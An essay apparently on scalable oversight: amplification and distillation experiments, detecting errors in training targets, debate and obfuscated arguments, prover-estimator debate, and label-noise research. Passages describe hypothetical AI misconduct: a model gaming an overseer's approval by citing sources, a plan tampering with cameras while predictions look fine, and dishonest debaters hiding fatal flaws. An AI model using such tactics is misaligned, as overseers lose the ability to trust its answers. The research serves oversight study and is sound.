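The learner trained without access to the true answers, yet it did almost as well as a model trained directly on them. This rules out the simplest objection to amplification, that a model cannot learn to answer hard questions correctly from targets that its own copies helped to make.

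### Why the learner trails its overseer

For the parcel puzzle, Christiano and colleagues plot the accuracy of the overseer and the learner during training, with separate curves for questions of different depth. A question's depth is the number of times $H$ and the copies would have to halve it to reach the bottom. The overseer quickly becomes almost perfect on two or three passes, because it can look those up without help from $X$. The learner then learns these answers, which lets the overseer handle four to seven passes, and so on up to 32 to 63.

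At every depth the learner is less accurate than the overseer it imitates. The overseer is in turn slightly less accurate at the next depth than the learner is at the current one, because it needs several correct replies from the learner to answer one question. Suppose the learner correctly answers about 98 per cent of questions with 31 passes. If its mistakes are independent, the overseer receives two correct replies, and so can answer a question with 63 passes, about $0.98^2 \approx 96$ per cent of the time. The learner will then do a little worse than the overseer. Such losses may or may not build up over many rounds, but on these puzzles they stayed small enough for the learner to do nearly as well as it would with ordinary training.

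In Hex, by contrast, the network came to play about as well as the search it had learned to imitate. It won 87 of 162 games against that search after Anthony and colleagues had trained it on three more batches of 100,000 positions, sampled from its own play. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A parcel question has one right answer, which the overseer nearly always gives, so a learner that gives a different answer is nearly always wrong. In Hex, the search's move is often one of several good ones and sometimes a mistake, so the network can choose a different move without losing the game.

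The curves also have a sawtooth shape because the learner's accuracy dropped for a while each time the puzzles got larger. The puzzles started with 8 people instead of 64 and grew whenever the learner could predict at least 85 per cent of its targets. The targets came from the overseer, so this rule measured agreement with the overseer, excluding questions on which the overseer returned a question mark instead of an answer. This was harmless here only because the overseer was nearly always right.

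### Correct answers at the bottom

The overseer was nearly always right because the researchers designed the puzzles that way. Each puzzle has what they call primitive questions, such as "Whom does Ann pass to?" When $H$ asks one of these, it immediately gets the correct answer from the puzzle itself, not from a copy of $X$. This gives the loop an outside check, because facts about the puzzle enter the targets without passing through the learner.

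The ways of splitting the questions were also sound. If both replies about 31 passes are right, the answer about 63 passes must be right too. The lookups determine the answers to the easiest questions, and those determine the answers to the next ones, so only the correct answers are consistent with both the lookups and the splitting.

Neither property would be enough alone. If the programmer had forgotten the last lookup for odd numbers, $H$ would have treated 31 passes followed by another 31 as 63. All the lookups would still be correct, but the target for 63 passes would name the wrong person. The learner could predict these targets just as well as the correct ones, and would presumably pass the 85 per cent mark just as soon. A lookup confirms only the fact that someone looked up, but the result of a Go game would expose this kind of mistake, because $z$ depends on everything that went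 into the moves, including how the search combined its evidence.

Some parts of the transit question are primitive questions that $H$ can look up, such as last year's passenger numbers or the cost of an existing tunnel. But $H$ can't look up the answer to "How will the new line change where people live?", and however far $H$ splits that question, some of the pieces will still be guesses. We also don't know that the splitting is sound, because $H$ could have perfect figures for passengers, cost and delays and still combine them badly.

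Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. OpenAI left out human participants at first because they would introduce complications, and planned to include them later.

### Language models and real tasks

Some recent projects apply parts of the loop to language models, with tasks much closer to real work. They differ from the 2018 experiments mainly in where the targets come from.

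*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline for a model that operates software. A larger DeepSeek model worked through tasks in simulated computer and web environments, and the smaller model learned from five million records of this work. For every correct command, the developers generated three faulty ones: one with the wrong type of value, one with a setting that doesn't exist, and one that was well formed but senseless, such as booking a flight in the past. The smaller model learned to recognise these errors, and the feedback was fast and accurate because the developers had put the errors in themselves. Later, the model learned to correct its failed attempts using a teacher's written criticism, which is only as good as the teacher. Copies of the learner didn't help make its targets in either stage, so the results provide little evidence about whether the original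 loop would work.

Fast feedback from a teacher can be a large practical advantage. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, traces a line of work on "on-policy distillation", in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades them step by step. It cites a report on the Qwen3 language models, in which this method reached 74.4 per cent on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition after 1,800 hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for its attempts, took 17,920 hours. The student learned from the teacher's opinion of each step, but the 74.4 per cent measures correctness, because the competition has known answers. In this case the teacher evidently knew enough mathematics for its opinions to lead the student to correct answers.

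In the same study, training an assistant on a company's internal documents lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 85 to 79 per cent. The researchers then used the model's earlier version as its teacher, which brought the score back up to 83 per cent. The student ended slightly short of its teacher, as the learner did in the parcel puzzle.

*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) is closer to the idea of turning slow thinking into a quick habit. It starts from the premise that a model that reasons at length works out the same procedure again in every task, whereas distillation could extract it once as a reusable skill. In tests of two models on four kinds of task, one model, a version of Qwen, got worse at the retail tasks. The researchers distilled each skill only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary if they repeated the process. They knew the retail skill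 had failed because they could score the tasks. A developer who only compared the skill with the reasoning it came from might have missed the problem.

These projects support the view that a model can learn useful quick answers from a slower or stronger system. They are weaker evidence about amplification on questions like the transit designs, because each had a teacher that was already good at the task, a test with known answers, or both.

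### The physician's hands

The physician who spread typhoid by feeling tongues with unwashed hands got feedback that was fast and clear but misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) takes his story from the medical author Lewis Thomas, who called him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", a cook who infected many people without being ill herself.

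Hogarth and colleagues explain such cases by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random noise. It is wicked if the information doesn't match, which can happen when people's own actions change what they learn from. For example, a personnel manager hires the applicants with high test scores and gives them excellent mentors. The new employees do well, and the manager credits the test, although the mentoring may explain their success. Hogarth and colleagues add that when a mismatch is systematic, seeing more cases might not help. Similarly, training on millions of targets might not help if the learner's own mistakes have shaped them.

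The loop can work like this. For example, a mistaken figure for the cost of tunnels can pass from the copies of $X$ into the targets and back again. But the learner's mistake is easier to detect than the physician's. His patients really did get typhoid, so anyone who checked his forecasts against the blood tests would have become more convinced of his skill. To discover his error, someone would have had to keep him away from some of the patients. The learner's belief doesn't affect what tunnels cost, at least until someone builds one on its advice, so comparing its figure with past bills would expose the mistake.

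The learner's answer to a question also doesn't usually affect its next target for that question directly. The target for 31 passes comes from a session about 15 passes, and the learner's answer for 31 passes isn't used. The shortest-path puzzle is an exception. To find the first point on a route, $H$ begins by asking a copy of $X$ that same question, so the learner's current answer helps determine its next target, as in the physician's case.

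The puzzle avoids this problem because $H$ goes on to check $X$'s answer. $H$ gets an alternative, which is either another answer from $X$ or a random neighbour of the starting point. It looks up whether each candidate really has a link from the starting point, and rejects any that doesn't. If both do, it asks how far each one is from the destination and keeps the closer. Copies of $X$ supply these distances and may be wrong, but $H$ also checks links when it works out the targets for distances. So $H$ doesn't treat $X$'s prediction as its own confirmation, and it regularly tests candidates that $X$ didn't suggest, as the physician would by examining patients nobody had suspected.

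AlphaGo Zero's training came closer to repeating the physician's mistake. To save computation, the program resigned games that the network rated as clearly lost. A resigned game counts as a loss, so if the network wrongly rated a position as hopeless, it would then train on the resulting loss as evidence that the rating was right. Silver and colleagues limited this problem by turning off resignation in 10 per cent of the games. They used these games to measure how often the program would have resigned a game that it could have won, and set the resignation threshold so that this happened less than 5 per cent of the time.

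A developer could do something similar for tunnels by looking up the answers to one in ten cost questions in the accounts of finished projects and comparing them with the answers the copies of $X$ would have given.

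## Can errors in the training answers be detected?

A developer can check a cost estimate against the accounts of finished projects, but most training questions have no such records. For the rest, the developer has to look for signs of error in the answers produced by amplification and elsewhere within the amplification and distillation loop.

Suppose $H$ wants to know what a 5-kilometre river tunnel will cost. One copy of $X$ replies that the most similar tunnel, a 4-kilometre one in a neighbouring city, cost $200 million per kilometre. Another replies that construction prices have since risen by 30 per cent. $H$ multiplies 5 by 200 by 1.3 and gets $1.3 billion, which becomes the target. But the $200 million was only the budget, and the city actually paid $300 million per kilometre. The target should have been $1.95 billion, so it is a third too low.

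### Contradictions and repeated attempts

$H$ can notice the mistake if another reply conflicts with it. For example, $H$ might also ask what the neighbouring city paid in total. If a copy correctly answers $1.2 billion, something must be wrong, because 4 kilometres at $200 million each would have cost only $800 million.

In the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used, the overseer returned a question mark whenever the replies from copies of the learner were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the shortest-path puzzle, for example, it did so when a copy named a first point on the route that no link led to. The learner was also trained on these question marks, which were easy to predict. A learner can therefore learn some of its overseer's uncertainty along with the answers.

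This check misses mistakes that are consistent with each other. In the shortest-path puzzle, a copy might name a point that does have a link but lies on a detour. The overseer would then count the steps along the detour and return too large a number without finding a contradiction. Likewise, if the copy that $H$ asks about the total also reads the budget, it will answer $800 million, and the two figures will agree.

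$H$ could instead run the whole session again, which is a good way to expose random errors. If each copy had a one-in-five chance of mistaking the budget for the bill, independently of the others, five attempts would all contain the mistake only about three times in 10,000. The attempts would usually disagree, and $H$ would know to look more closely or could take a vote. But every copy may remember the budget instead of the final bill, perhaps because newspapers printed it more often. All five attempts would then give $1.3 billion, and their agreement could make the error look like a well-established fact.

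### Asking a different model

Copies of one model have the same training and the same weights, so $H$ might do better to ask a model from another developer. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

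where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two equally accurate models would agree if their mistakes had nothing to do with each other. Each model gives a probability for every option, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ uses these probabilities rather than just the top choices.

For example, suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right 64 per cent of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3 per cent of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42. A value of 0 would mean they agreed no more often than independent models would.

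Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models were more alike, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so a second opinion from a better model might still leave fewer errors in total, but the second model would miss a larger share of the mistakes that the first one makes.

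A second model can also mark an answer instead of producing its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they were still significant. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

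The same paper gives a reason to want a model and its teacher to differ. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, a stronger model trained on a weaker one's answers gained more on tasks where the two were less alike. The relationship held, but was much weaker, after the researchers accounted for the gap in accuracy. In amplification, the teacher is largely made of copies of the learner. Splitting questions makes the group's answers differ from a single copy's, but it does not change how any copy would answer a question about the neighbouring city's tunnel.

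The models tested all date from before the spring of 2025, and the measure of similarity covers only multiple-choice questions. The findings are also correlations, so they don't show that similarity causes the bias. Showing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

### Reading the working

A person can also read the transcript of the session, which is the best way to catch a bad split. If $H$ had forgotten about rising prices, or had added the 30 per cent to the wrong figure, a careful reader would probably notice. But the transcript does not reveal the budget mistake, because "$200 million per kilometre" looks just like a correct reply. To catch that mistake, the reader has to ask where the figure came from or look it up.

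People may not be very good at detecting errors, even with plenty of time. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) begins by re-examining a well-known result from Bowman and colleagues (2022). In that study, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. This seemed to show that people can get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it.

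Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. In the transcripts for a set of exam-style questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The researchers did not find the same pattern on questions about long stories, which participants could not answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the stories in full.

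Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered two-option questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which got 75 per cent right on its own. Half could only chat with the model and got 69 per cent right. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both options and got 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each received 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation to or from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things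 to look into when checking its answer.

| | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and their own research | 74% |
| People who also had GPT-4's research suggestions | 73% |

The two groups of people did not differ significantly. Someone who accepted every answer without doing the research would have done about as well as either group.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. Many reasoned that if they had found nothing against the answer, it was probably correct. GPT-4's suggestions were only moderately useful. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought 39 per cent of the suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

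$H$ could easily do the same thing with the tunnel. $H$ might search for the neighbouring city's project, find three newspaper articles from the year the council approved it, and see $200 million in all of them. $H$ would then be more confident in a wrong figure. A civil engineer would probably have asked straight away whether the $200 million was a budget or a final bill. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods of oversight, and they note that their results may not apply to better methods or to experts.

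### What the copy knew

The copy that gave the figure may have had the information that $H$ needed. For example, it might have taken the $200 million from a document headed "Approved budget" and left out the heading. The informed oversight problem is whether an overseer can know what information a model had when it produced an answer.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer who gives an agent's action $y$ a score $B(y)$ and wants the agent to maximise the action's true value, $U(y)$. If $B(y)$ is as good an estimate of $U(y)$ as the agent could make, the agent gets the best score by taking the best action. But if the agent knows something about the action that the overseer does not, a bad action may get a high score. This can happen even if the overseer is more intelligent. For example, a teacher may be much cleverer than a student and still not know that the student copied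 an essay from an obscure book.

In the 2018 experiments, $X$ had no particular reason to deceive the overseer, because it was learning to imitate the overseer's answers rather than to earn a score. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, the overseer's judgments would instead train a model of what the overseer approves of, and $X$ would learn to score well on that model. If $H$ approved of cost estimates that came with a source, $X$ could score well by citing the budget, whether or not it had information about the final bill.

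Amplification may address this problem because the overseer contains several copies of the model, and so should have access to at least as much knowledge as one copy. *Towards formalizing universality* calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is, roughly, better informed than any simpler computation, and argues that the safety of amplification largely depends on whether an idealised version of the overseer has this property.

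$H$ may fail to extract knowledge even with access to it. $H$ could ask another copy whether $200 million was the budget or the final bill, but only if $H$ thought of the question. The copy would then have to use its knowledge of the tunnel, even though its training has rewarded it only for predicting what the overseer would say.

This second difficulty later became a research problem of its own. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. Somebody uses it to choose a plan, and the plan tampers with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may contain the information that the pictures are false, but its predictions of them look fine. A copy that predicts $H$'s verdict on the tunnel could be in a similar position. The Alignment Research Center would like to build, among other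 things, a tool for telling whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons" (*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). Such a tool could in principle flag the $1.3 billion even if nobody thought to ask about the budget.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Another way to use the copies' knowledge is to make one of them a critic. A critic that knew about the overrun could write, "The $200 million is the budget. See page 3 of the final accounts." $H$ would then only have to check page 3, which is much easier than working out what might be wrong. But if every copy believes that the tunnel cost $200 million per kilometre, the critic will believe it too.

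Debate is a more elaborate form of criticism. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question and narrow their disagreement until it reaches a point that a person can judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests of this method in which people played the debaters. Many of the tests used physics problems. The dishonest debaters could often make an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

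Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller numbers that nobody has found. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, because quick tests show that RSA-2048 is not prime. But to say which claim is false, the honest debater would have to know something about where the factors are. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and nearly every range that anyone checks will contain no factors, as claimed.

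For physics problems, a dishonest debater could support the wrong answer with a sub-claim that sounds reasonable but has about an even chance of being false, then defend that sub-claim the same way. After enough steps, the argument contains many assumptions, some of them false, and the opponent does not know which.

This can happen even with an honest cost estimate. Suppose a contractor's estimate for the river tunnel has 1,000 items, all of which look reasonable. An engineer who has seen fifty such tunnels may be sure the total is too low, because nearly all of them cost more than estimated, but still be unable to say which item is wrong. If exactly one item is wrong, checking 50 at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

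Barnes and Christiano think that obfuscated arguments might be an important limit on amplification as well as debate. They point out that experts often have good reason to be 90 per cent confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The engineer's confidence comes from intuition, learned from many tunnels and what they finally cost. It can predict the total better than 1,000 careful sub-answers, but an overseer that accepts only flaws it can see will ignore that intuition.

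Rejecting every long argument whose steps all have to be right can mean rejecting honest arguments too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics problems, each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step, which they thought was probably too much to ask. They conclude that one can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few.

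### Making the debater find the flaw

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach its answer through short reasoning that people can't follow, while an argument they could check may be far too long to write out. Debaters can therefore explore only part of that argument, and natural ways of doing so run into the problem of obfuscated arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One debater, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into sub-claims. The other, Bob, only has to give the probability that each sub-claim is true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then has to choose a sub-claim on which Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

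Imagine that Alice says the tunnel estimate is right, and divides it into ten headings. Bob is sure that exactly one heading is wrong but has no idea which. He therefore gives each heading a 90 per cent chance of being right, and gives the estimate as a whole no chance. Alice now has to challenge one of his numbers. Leaving out a factor that makes later rounds count for more, her reward is

$$s\,(o - p),$$

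where $p$ is Bob's probability, $o$ is 1 if the heading turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong, and $s$ is 1 if Alice said that Bob's number was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Suppose she says that 90 per cent is too low for "tunnel lining". If the heading is right, she gains 0.1, and if it is wrong, she loses 0.9. If she does not know where the flaw is either, her average gain is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. Under the older rules, Bob would have lost because he could not find the flaw. Under these rules, Alice gets nothing from hiding it.

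In the full protocol, the debate continues inside the heading Alice chose. Until the last round, $o$ comes from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of sub-claims, so Alice gains if he contradicts himself. In the last round, a person decides. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about these rules. If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she can expect to earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, where $d$ is the number of levels in the argument and $\rho$ measures how fragile it is. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is also a Bob for whom, on average over the questions,

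$$\text{Alice's reward} \le \frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

The margin $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small if Bob has enough computing power, so Alice can't do well on average unless her answers are mostly right.

The first result assumes that Alice can answer all the sub-questions in her argument and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. For example, suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so $\rho = 4$. An estimate that is right only if all ten headings are right has $\rho = 10$.

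Stability can greatly reduce the number of debates needed for training. With ten sub-claims at each of three levels, a debate that picked sub-claims at random would find a single flaw about once in 1,000 attempts. If $\rho$ is 4, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is closer to $4^3 = 64$. When Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, even if it is correct. This is safer than accepting a flawed argument, but it means that some true answers are rejected.

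The calculation for the river tunnel is unstable because one wrong figure for one comparable tunnel changes the total by a third. $H$ could make it more stable by asking for the final costs of twenty finished tunnels and taking the median. A budget given in place of one final cost would then hardly change the result, so nobody would need to find the error. But the answer would still be too low if the copies gave budgets for all twenty.

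The proofs show that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so training would have to find him in some other way. The computation he needs also grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims in each split. The formula contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected. Most importantly for the tunnel, the protocol takes the person's judgment in the last round as correct. If the person also mistakes the budget for the final bill, Alice can win with the wrong figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgment as a problem for future protocols.

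### Comparing with known answers

The neighbouring city's accounts show that it paid $1.2 billion for 4 kilometres, or $300 million per kilometre, which would expose the mistake however many copies, critics and judges agreed on $200 million. Of the methods here, only an outside check like this works as well on shared errors as on random ones. Researchers also used outside checks to find the weaknesses of the other methods. Goel and colleagues had the correct answers to the multiple-choice questions, so they could tell that the Qwen judge had ranked two models in the wrong order. Because experts had verified the correct answers, Recchia and colleagues could tell that people were becoming more confident in wrong ones.

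The source of the known answer still matters. A developer who compared the copy's reply with a database of tunnel costs would not detect the error if the people who compiled the database had also used budgets.

A check on the final answer alone can miss mistakes that cancel out. Suppose the copy that reported on construction prices had said they rose by 95 per cent instead of 30. $H$ would have multiplied 5 by 200 by 1.95 and reached the correct total of $1.95 billion from two wrong figures. The learner would get a good target for this tunnel. But "How much have construction prices risen?" is also a training question, and the copies would give the same wrong answer when $H$ asked about a bridge. It is therefore better to check sub-answers as well as totals.

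Known answers are also more common for some kinds of questions than others. A random sample of cost questions can help a developer decide how far to trust the copies' answers about tunnels, but it provides little evidence of how well they can predict passenger numbers thirty years ahead.

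## What does the model learn if the errors are random?

Outside checks are too scarce to catch every mistake, so the learner will train on some wrong answers. If the errors are random, it can still become more accurate than its overseer, because it fits what similar questions have in common and the errors mostly cancel.

### Twenty-five targets and one rule

Suppose 25 training questions each ask whether a tunnel will need pumps. All 25 tunnels lie below the water table, so the right answer is always "yes". The overseer has a 20 per cent chance of getting each question wrong, independently of the others, perhaps because a copy of $X$ sometimes misreads a depth. On average, the learner sees 20 targets of "yes" and 5 of "no", and nothing distinguishes the tunnels with wrong targets from the rest. If the learner gives the same answer for every tunnel below the water table, "yes" fits the targets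 best.

The learner will settle on "no" only if at least 13 of the 25 targets are wrong. The probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{25-k}\approx 0.0004,$$

or about 0.04 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single answer from the overseer. In the rare case where the learner does settle on "no", however, it will be wrong about every tunnel of this kind.

The calculation assumes that one rule covers all 25 tunnels and that the learner treats them alike. If the tunnels fell into five equal groups with different rules, the learner would have only five targets for each rule, and the majority would be wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. The overseer also has to be right more than half the time, preferably by a good margin. With an error rate of 45 per cent, the majority of 25 targets would be wrong about 31 per cent of the time, and getting back to 0.04 per cent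 would take roughly 1,100 targets.

The independence of the errors matters even more. If the overseer took all 25 depths from one map that had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the targets would either all be right or all be wrong, and 25 of them would be no better than one. The errors also wouldn't cancel if the overseer were wrong about every tunnel in clay, even if only a fifth of the tunnels were in clay.

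The errors do not have to vary when the overseer repeats a session. For example, a misprint in one tunnel's records might lead the overseer to give the same wrong answer about that tunnel every time. Repeating the session would not expose the mistake, but the answers about the other 24 tunnels would still outweigh it.

Numerical answers need more care, because random mistakes can still all be in the same direction. Suppose each session about the river tunnel has a one-in-five chance of using the neighbouring city's budget of $1.3 billion instead of its final bill of $1.95 billion. The answers will then average $1.82 billion, which is about 7 per cent too low, and running more sessions will not correct this. A model trained to minimise squared error will move towards this average, while one trained to minimise absolute error will move towards the median, which is correct.

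Language models assign probabilities to possible answers and often draw one at random. A model that predicts the overseer perfectly will give "no" a probability of 20 per cent for a tunnel below the water table. If it draws its answer at random from these probabilities, it will be wrong as often as the overseer. The errors cancel only if it gives the answer it rates as most probable.

### Networks trained on wrong labels

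Neural networks can tolerate a surprising number of random errors. *Who Said What* (2017) took 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and replaced some of the correct labels with random wrong ones. It then trained a network on these images and tested it on new ones.

| Wrong labels in training | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

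The result in the last row is possible because the wrong labels, though in the majority, were evenly divided among nine digits. Among images of a 3, the label "3" therefore appeared 20 per cent of the time, and each of the other labels only about 9 per cent. When there are more than two possible answers, the model can learn the right one even if most labels are wrong, as long as the right label is the most common.

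The same paper estimates the value of a noisy label from its mutual information with the truth, which is how much seeing the label reduces uncertainty about the right answer. A correct label for one of ten equally common digits provides 3.32 bits. If 80 per cent of the labels are wrong, each provides only about 0.06 bits, so the 50,000 noisy labels contain about as much information as 1,000 correct ones. The pump targets are much more informative because, with a 20 per cent error rate, each provides 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. Three or four of them therefore contain about as much information as one perfect target.

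*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) went further, with labels that were right only 1 per cent more often than chance. Networks trained on them still read more than 90 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. A network adjusts itself to the average of each batch of training examples. In a batch of 100 pump questions, about 80 targets push the network towards "yes" and 20 towards "no", leaving a net push of 60 in the right direction. Random errors weaken the push without reversing it, so larger batches can partly make up for them, though the training set also has to be large enough.

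Amplification is well suited to this because $H'$ can produce very many targets. But handwritten digits are an easy case. A network trained on correct labels can read them almost perfectly, so the image contains nearly all the information needed to identify the digit. The cues needed to predict who will govern a country in twenty years are missing, and averaging many noisy forecasts would not supply them.

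### Memorising the targets

A large enough network can also learn each target separately. In the pump example, it could memorise which five tunnels had the target "no" and match all 25 targets, but it would then be wrong about the same tunnels as the overseer. If it judged a new tunnel by copying the target of the most similar old one, it would also be wrong 20 per cent of the time, because it would rely on one target instead of 25.

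The memorising network agrees with all the training targets, while a network that has learned the correct rule agrees with only 80 per cent, so the memorising network looks better when judged by agreement. *SETOL* (2025), a theoretical paper on how neural networks learn, points out that agreement with a teacher that makes mistakes measures fidelity to the teacher, not accuracy. A developer who keeps training until the learner matches every target may therefore be teaching it the errors.

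Targets kept out of training give a fairer comparison, even if they contain as many errors. The network with the correct rule will still match 80 per cent of them. The one that copies a similar tunnel will match a new target when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68 per cent of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$).

If all the errors are random, the developer can even estimate the learner's accuracy without an outside check. For yes-or-no questions with an error rate of $p$, a learner that agrees with a share $m$ of the new targets has an accuracy of

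$$a = \frac{m-p}{1-2p}.$$

This gives 100 per cent for the first network and 80 per cent for the second. We could find $p$ by running some sessions twice, provided that the errors vary between attempts, since two attempts with an error rate of 20 per cent disagree 32 per cent of the time. But if some of the errors have a pattern, the formula gives too high a figure, because the learner can increase its agreement by reproducing them.

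Matching every training target is not always so harmful. *SETOL* also notes that networks can generalise well even when trained until they fit noisy data exactly. For example, a network might store the five wrong targets as isolated exceptions and apply the right rule to every other tunnel. It would then do no better than the overseer on the 25 training questions, but could do much better on new ones.

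A second distillation can also help. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) analyses a teacher network that learns from partly wrong labels and a student that learns from the teacher's predictions. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is wrong, the teacher in this analysis gets only a fraction $1-p$ of cases right, so it doesn't benefit from the errors being random. The student can do better if $p$ is within a certain range, because it learns from "soft" labels, which are probabilities and can show that the teacher is less sure of some answers than others. The student does better over a wider range of $p$ than the paper's proof covers.

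Real mistakes may affect a model differently from artificial ones. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) found that networks trained on images were harmed much less by wrong labels from the web than by random wrong labels. The paper's hypothesis is that an image with a wrong label from the web is usually still related to that label in appearance or meaning, whereas a random label can be completely unrelated.

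Earlier work on artificial errors found that networks learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later, which suggests stopping training early. But with the web errors, networks may not learn the patterns first. An overseer's mistakes are probably more like the web errors, because someone who misjudges a tunnel usually does so for a reason. Experiments with randomly changed labels may therefore be a poor guide to when a developer should stop training.

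### Formulas that beat the clinicians they imitate

Psychologists found a similar effect in people long before these experiments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a clinician's judgments could be improved without knowing which ones were right. He suspected that they could, because boredom, fatigue and illness make clinicians judge the same case differently on different days. A formula that captured a clinician's usual way of judging would judge the same case the same way every time.

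Goldberg used judgments that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had read the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and Goldberg treated the diagnosis as the right answer. For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to find the weights.

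Of the 29 formulas, 25 matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did. Goldberg made the comparison by dividing up the judgments he already had, although Kahneman and Klein say the psychologists went on to judge a new set of patients. When he fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

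The formulas usually won by a small margin. Their average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. The lens model equation shows why the gain was so small. A formula applies its weights with perfect consistency, so its correlation with the truth is $GR_e$, and its advantage over the judge is

$$GR_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}.$$

The first term is the accuracy the formula gains by being consistent, and the second is the accuracy it loses by leaving out the judge's useful exceptions, such as a combination of scores that means more than the scores do separately. With Goldberg's average values, the first term is about 0.072 and the second about 0.046, so the formulas lost more than half of what they gained. In one of the seven groups of patients, the exceptions were useful enough to make the psychologists more accurate than the formulas, with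 an average correlation of 0.20 against 0.13.

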